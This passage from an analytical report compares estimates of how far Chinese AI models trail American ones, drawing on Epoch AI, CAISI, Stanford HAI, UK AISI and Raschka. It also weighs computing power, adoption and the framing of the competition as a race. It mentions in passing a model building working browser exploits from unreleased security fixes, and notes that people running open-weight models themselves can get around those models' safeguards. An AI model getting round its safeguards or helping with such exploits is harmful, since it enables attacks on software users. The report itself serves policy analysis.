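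The mindset Hassabis described may partly be a sensible response to scarcity, because a team with few chips has good reason to avoid experiments that will probably fail. Lin suggested that scarcity could even help by forcing engineers to design algorithms and hardware together, but he thought the chance of this producing innovation was not very large.

The disagreement matters for the export controls. If mindset is the main obstacle, selling China more chips would help its laboratories follow more closely but wouldn't lead them to an invention comparable to the transformer. If Lin is right about computing power, the chips would also allow for the failed experiments that invention requires, and his 20 per cent figure would have to rise.

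## How the claims compare with measurements, and whether there is one race

Epoch AI made the measurement closest in time to Demis Hassabis's remark in January 2026 that Chinese models might be months behind. The institute combines results from many tests into one score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and its comparison of the two countries includes models released up to December 2025. It found that every frontier model since 2023 had come from the United States, and that Chinese models had trailed by between four and 14 months, with an average of seven.

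### Hassabis's estimate in January 2026

For each day, Epoch takes the best Chinese model available and finds the last date on which the best American model was no better. It treats scores within one point of each other as equal. The lag is the time since that date, so it grows by a day every day until a stronger Chinese model comes out, and then it drops. The lag peaked at 14 months in May 2024, when a Chinese model first overtook GPT-4.

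In January 2026 the lag was growing again. No Chinese model had overtaken OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, and the best Chinese score in Epoch's data, for Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, was about a point and a half lower. By Epoch's rule, that made the lag about nine months when Hassabis spoke, unless a better Chinese model had appeared in the meantime. The margins of error for the two models overlap widely, so nine months is a rough figure. CAISI (2025), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, didn't estimate the lag in months, but it had similarly found in November that Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking was the most capable Chinese model at its release but still behind the leading American ones.

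Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 154, almost nine points above Qwen3-Max. According to Epoch AI, the frontier had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, a gain of nine points takes between seven and eight months.

"A matter of months" was therefore right. The six months Hassabis mentioned at Davos was within Epoch's range but probably slightly understated China's lag, and understated it more if he was thinking of Google's unreleased models. Epoch found no gap close to Jensen Huang's "nanoseconds", or even as short as Kai-Fu Lee's three months, although Lee was speaking only of some core technologies.

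### The small gap on Stanford's chart

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), by contrast, lists among its technical performance highlights that the gap between American and Chinese models "has effectively closed". The evidence comes from Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models and vote for the better one. Arena turns the votes into scores similar to chess ratings. In March 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had 1,503 points and ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview had 1,464, a gap of 39 points, or 2.7 per cent.

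The 2.7 per cent figure means very little, because the zero on such a scale is arbitrary. If Arena added 1,000 points to every model's score, the figure would fall to 1.6 per cent without any change in the votes. Under the usual chess formula, a 39-point lead means that voters prefer the American model about 56 per cent of the time. That is a small advantage, but in February 2025 the gap between DeepSeek's R1 and OpenAI's o1 was only five points, which is close to a coin toss. By Stanford's figures, the gap widened over the year in which it had supposedly closed.

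The Next Web (2026) made the change since 2023 look more exact than it was by reporting that the gap had "collapsed to 2.7%" from between 17.5 and 31.6 percentage points. The older figures are differences in results on ordinary tests, and the new one is a percentage of an Arena score, so you can't subtract one from the other.

None of this settles how far behind China is, because a score gap can grow or shrink while the time lag stays the same. In an invented example, China is always six months behind. The best US model scores 60 in January, 70 in July, 73 the next January and 88 the July after that, so the gap is ten points in the first July, three in the next January and 15 in the second July. A newspaper could have reported that China was catching up and then that it was falling further behind.

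Two measures give different impressions of R1. It nearly tied with the best American model on Arena, but Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used an index built from test results and put it 130 days behind at its release.

Stanford HAI cites research by Singh and colleagues, who argued that developers can privately test variants of a model on Arena, and that more Arena data improves results on Arena-style tests. A company may therefore rank high partly because it has learned what Arena's voters like.

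### Why the time lags differ

Several groups estimated the lag again during 2026. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro, and in July CAISI (2026) assessed GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Zhipu, now called Z.ai. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) examined hacking ability in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. Epoch's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, by Jaeho Lee and Barry, did the same in October. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about how language models work, published his calculation on 3 December.

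| Date | Source | What was compared with the US frontier | Time lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data to December 2025 | Epoch AI | Best Chinese model, many tests | 7 months on average since 2023 |
| May 2026 | CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, tests in five fields | About 8 months |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | Best open-weight model, many tests | 4 months on average since January |
| July 2026 | CAISI | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months overall, 4 in cybersecurity |
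| Mid-2026 | UK AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months |
| October 2026 | Barry | GLM-5.3, cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |
| December 2026 | Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro, one general index | About 3 months |

The rows differ in too many ways, above all in the choice of tests, for the last column to show that China's lag shrank from seven months to three.

DeepSeek's V4 Pro is the clearest case. On the tests DeepSeek picked for its own report, it was about level with American models released two months earlier. On CAISI's tests, it was about level with GPT-5, which was eight months old. CAISI estimates an ability for each model and a difficulty for each task, and assumes that the chance of success depends on the difference between the two. The results were close in mathematics, where V4 Pro solved 96 or 97 per cent of the problems in three competitions and OpenAI's GPT-5.5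 solved 96 to 100 per cent. But V4 Pro solved 46 per cent of a set of abstract puzzles, while GPT-5.5 solved 79 per cent. On translating software between programming languages, V4 Pro scored 44 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 78 per cent.

The overall lag therefore depends on how much weight the puzzles get. CAISI gave its five fields equal weight, although its published results include three mathematics tests and only one each for cybersecurity and abstract reasoning. A plain average of all the tests would have made V4 Pro look better. Neither weighting is the only correct one. CAISI may have an interest in the outcome, since it belongs to the Commerce Department, which also administers the export controls, but it committed to its tests before seeing the results. DeepSeek had an obvious interest in choosing tests on which its model did well.

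The measured lag also depends on whether the tests are public. The puzzles and the software test are private, so developers can't train models on the answers. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, used 17 tests and found that open-weight models were eight to ten months behind on the private ones, but only four to six months behind on the public ones. Some developers may have tuned their models to public tests, deliberately or not, or the private tests may cover harder work. In either case, public tests alone would understate the lag for most practical purposes.

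How close Chinese models appear to American ones can depend on the skill tested. On 18 July 2026, Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) reported that Moonshot's new model had "all but erased" the American lead, citing Arena's tests of front-end coding, which means building the parts of a website that users see. Five days later, UK AISI / CAISI (2026) published a preliminary evaluation of the same model's hacking skills. They asked it to write attacks on 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Kimi K3 never managed to run code of its own choosing on the target, while the strongest models did so for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. In a simulated company network, it completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models.

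Chinese models are not always weaker at hacking than at other tasks. CAISI assessed GLM-5.2 as closer to the frontier in cybersecurity than overall. UK AISI found that the lag in cybersecurity, which was six to ten months through most of 2025, had since narrowed.

Most leading Chinese models are open-weight, so researchers often use one group to stand in for the other. The substitution was poor in earlier years, when Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, an American open-weight model, was only 71 days behind the frontier at launch by Raschka's count. This is probably partly why Epoch AI put the open-weight lag at three months in October 2025, well below its average for China. Counting only open-weight models can also overstate China's lag, because it leaves out models such as ByteDance's Dola-Seed, the highest-scoring Chinese model on Arena in March 2026, which was ten points above the best open-weight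 model.

Even with one model and one test, the size of the gap depends on which dates are used. Moonshot offered Kimi K3.1 Pro to paying customers on 23 October (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*) and released the weights on 4 November. Raschka found that it matched the score of Claude Fable 5.1, which was 52 days old when customers could first use Kimi, 64 days old when the weights came out, and 93 days old when he did his calculation. His "three months" is the longest figure because, like Epoch's daily figure, it includes the time since the Chinese release. The 52-day figure is the best measure of how quickly Moonshot caught up with that score.

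Comparing models over several years is also difficult because old tests become too easy and new ones are too hard for old models. SemiAnalysis therefore set the best result of each era to 100, and found DeepSeek's V3 within two points of GPT-4o in December 2024. This method keeps scores comparable within an era but hides how much the best models improved between eras. Raschka instead used an index designed for comparisons over time.

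All of these measurements leave out models that companies have built but not released, so, as Raschka notes, laboratories may have reached a given score earlier than the measurements show. This applies to both countries, but it can still distort both the size of the lag and how it changes over time. If American companies started holding their models back three months longer, China's measured lag would shrink by about three months without any Chinese progress.

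### Chips, robots and downloads

The United States has a much larger lead in computing power than in models. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that, according to Epoch's data on chip imports, about 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power added since 2022 went to the United States and about 10 per cent to China. That ratio of roughly seven to one is somewhat below the ten to a hundred times that Alibaba's Lin Junyang had guessed. But this ratio compares countries, and Chinese companies can rent chips abroad.

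Bogaart and colleagues also reported that new capacity doubles every nine months. If China's stock of chips grew at that pace, it would take a little over two years to become seven times as large. So, very roughly, China is two years behind in chips and well under a year behind in models. Chinese laboratories evidently get a lot out of their chips, learn a lot from what American laboratories have already done, or both.

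Use is much harder to compare, because there is no agreed unit. China installs industrial robots at nine times the American rate, according to The Next Web's summary of the AI Index, but a robot welding car doors may use no modern AI. Driverless taxis are a better test, and they favour China less clearly. Stanford HAI reports that Waymo reached about 450,000 trips a week in five American cities in 2025, while the Chinese service Apollo Go completed 11 million fully driverless rides, or about 210,000 a week. These figures cover only one company from each country, and the real difference was smaller, because Waymo's is a level it reached during the year and Apollo Go's is an average for the whole year.

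Price affects how widely a model spreads, and Chinese companies often charge less. Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro at half the price of Claude Opus 5.5. CAISI measured the cost of finishing a task, not just the listed price, and found DeepSeek's V4 Pro cheaper than a comparable small OpenAI model on five of seven tests. V4 Pro ranged from 53 per cent cheaper to 41 per cent more expensive, so whether a customer saves money depends on the task.

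China leads in open-weight models. Raschka compared Kimi K3.1 Pro with Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, and found Ergo about three months further behind the frontier. A developer who needs to run a model on their own machines would probably start with a Chinese one. These scores measure model quality, not usage, but anyone who can't or won't depend on an American company's service has good reason to care more about this lead than the one on Epoch's chart.

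### One race or several

One argument against speaking of a single race is that who is ahead depends on what is measured. There is no obvious way to weigh an American lead in chips against a Chinese lead in open-weight models or factory robots. Paul Triolo and Graham Webster raised this difficulty in 2017, when they doubted that one nation could lead in AI generally.

The other objection is to treating countries as the competitors, because a national lead is the lead of whichever company is in front, and its domestic rivals don't automatically share it. On Arena in March 2026, the top four American companies were within 22 points of each other, a spread more than half as large as the gap between the best American and best Chinese models. Meta, with 1,335 points, was 114 behind Alibaba and 89 behind DeepSeek.

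A defender of the usual question can accept all of this and still hold that frontier capability deserves tracking by itself, because some abilities matter as soon as one model has them, however few people use it. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* listed an experiment in which GLM-5.3 used security fixes for the Firefox browser that had not yet reached users to build working attacks on six versions, for about $1,000 each. CAISI also points out that people who run an open-weight model themselves can get around its safeguards. If an American company finds that its newest closed model can do something dangerous, the time lag is a rough estimate of how long defenders have before anyone can download a model that can do the same.

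This is a strong argument for measuring the lag but a weaker one for calling the whole thing a race. A security official needs to know whether the lag is four months or ten, whichever country is behind. Adoption figures don't provide that information, but an investor can't judge from the lag which country's factories will gain most from AI.

Calling the competition a race may also affect policy. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that talk of a race carries risks even if nobody is seriously racing, because it can encourage developers to cut corners on safety and can make conflict more likely. Their argument concerns incentives and race language in general, and they did not measure the effects of any particular headline. Press coverage has since used stronger language, with Axios describing a "global competition for supremacy" with perhaps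 the highest stakes since the development of the nuclear bomb.

If they are right about the incentives, the size of the reported gap matters as well as the word "race". A company that believes its rivals are eight months behind can spend two more months testing a model and keep most of its lead, but if it believes they have caught up, it may decide it can't spare the time. In the same week of July 2026, that company could have read that Kimi K3 had nearly erased the American lead and that Kimi K3 was far behind at hacking.
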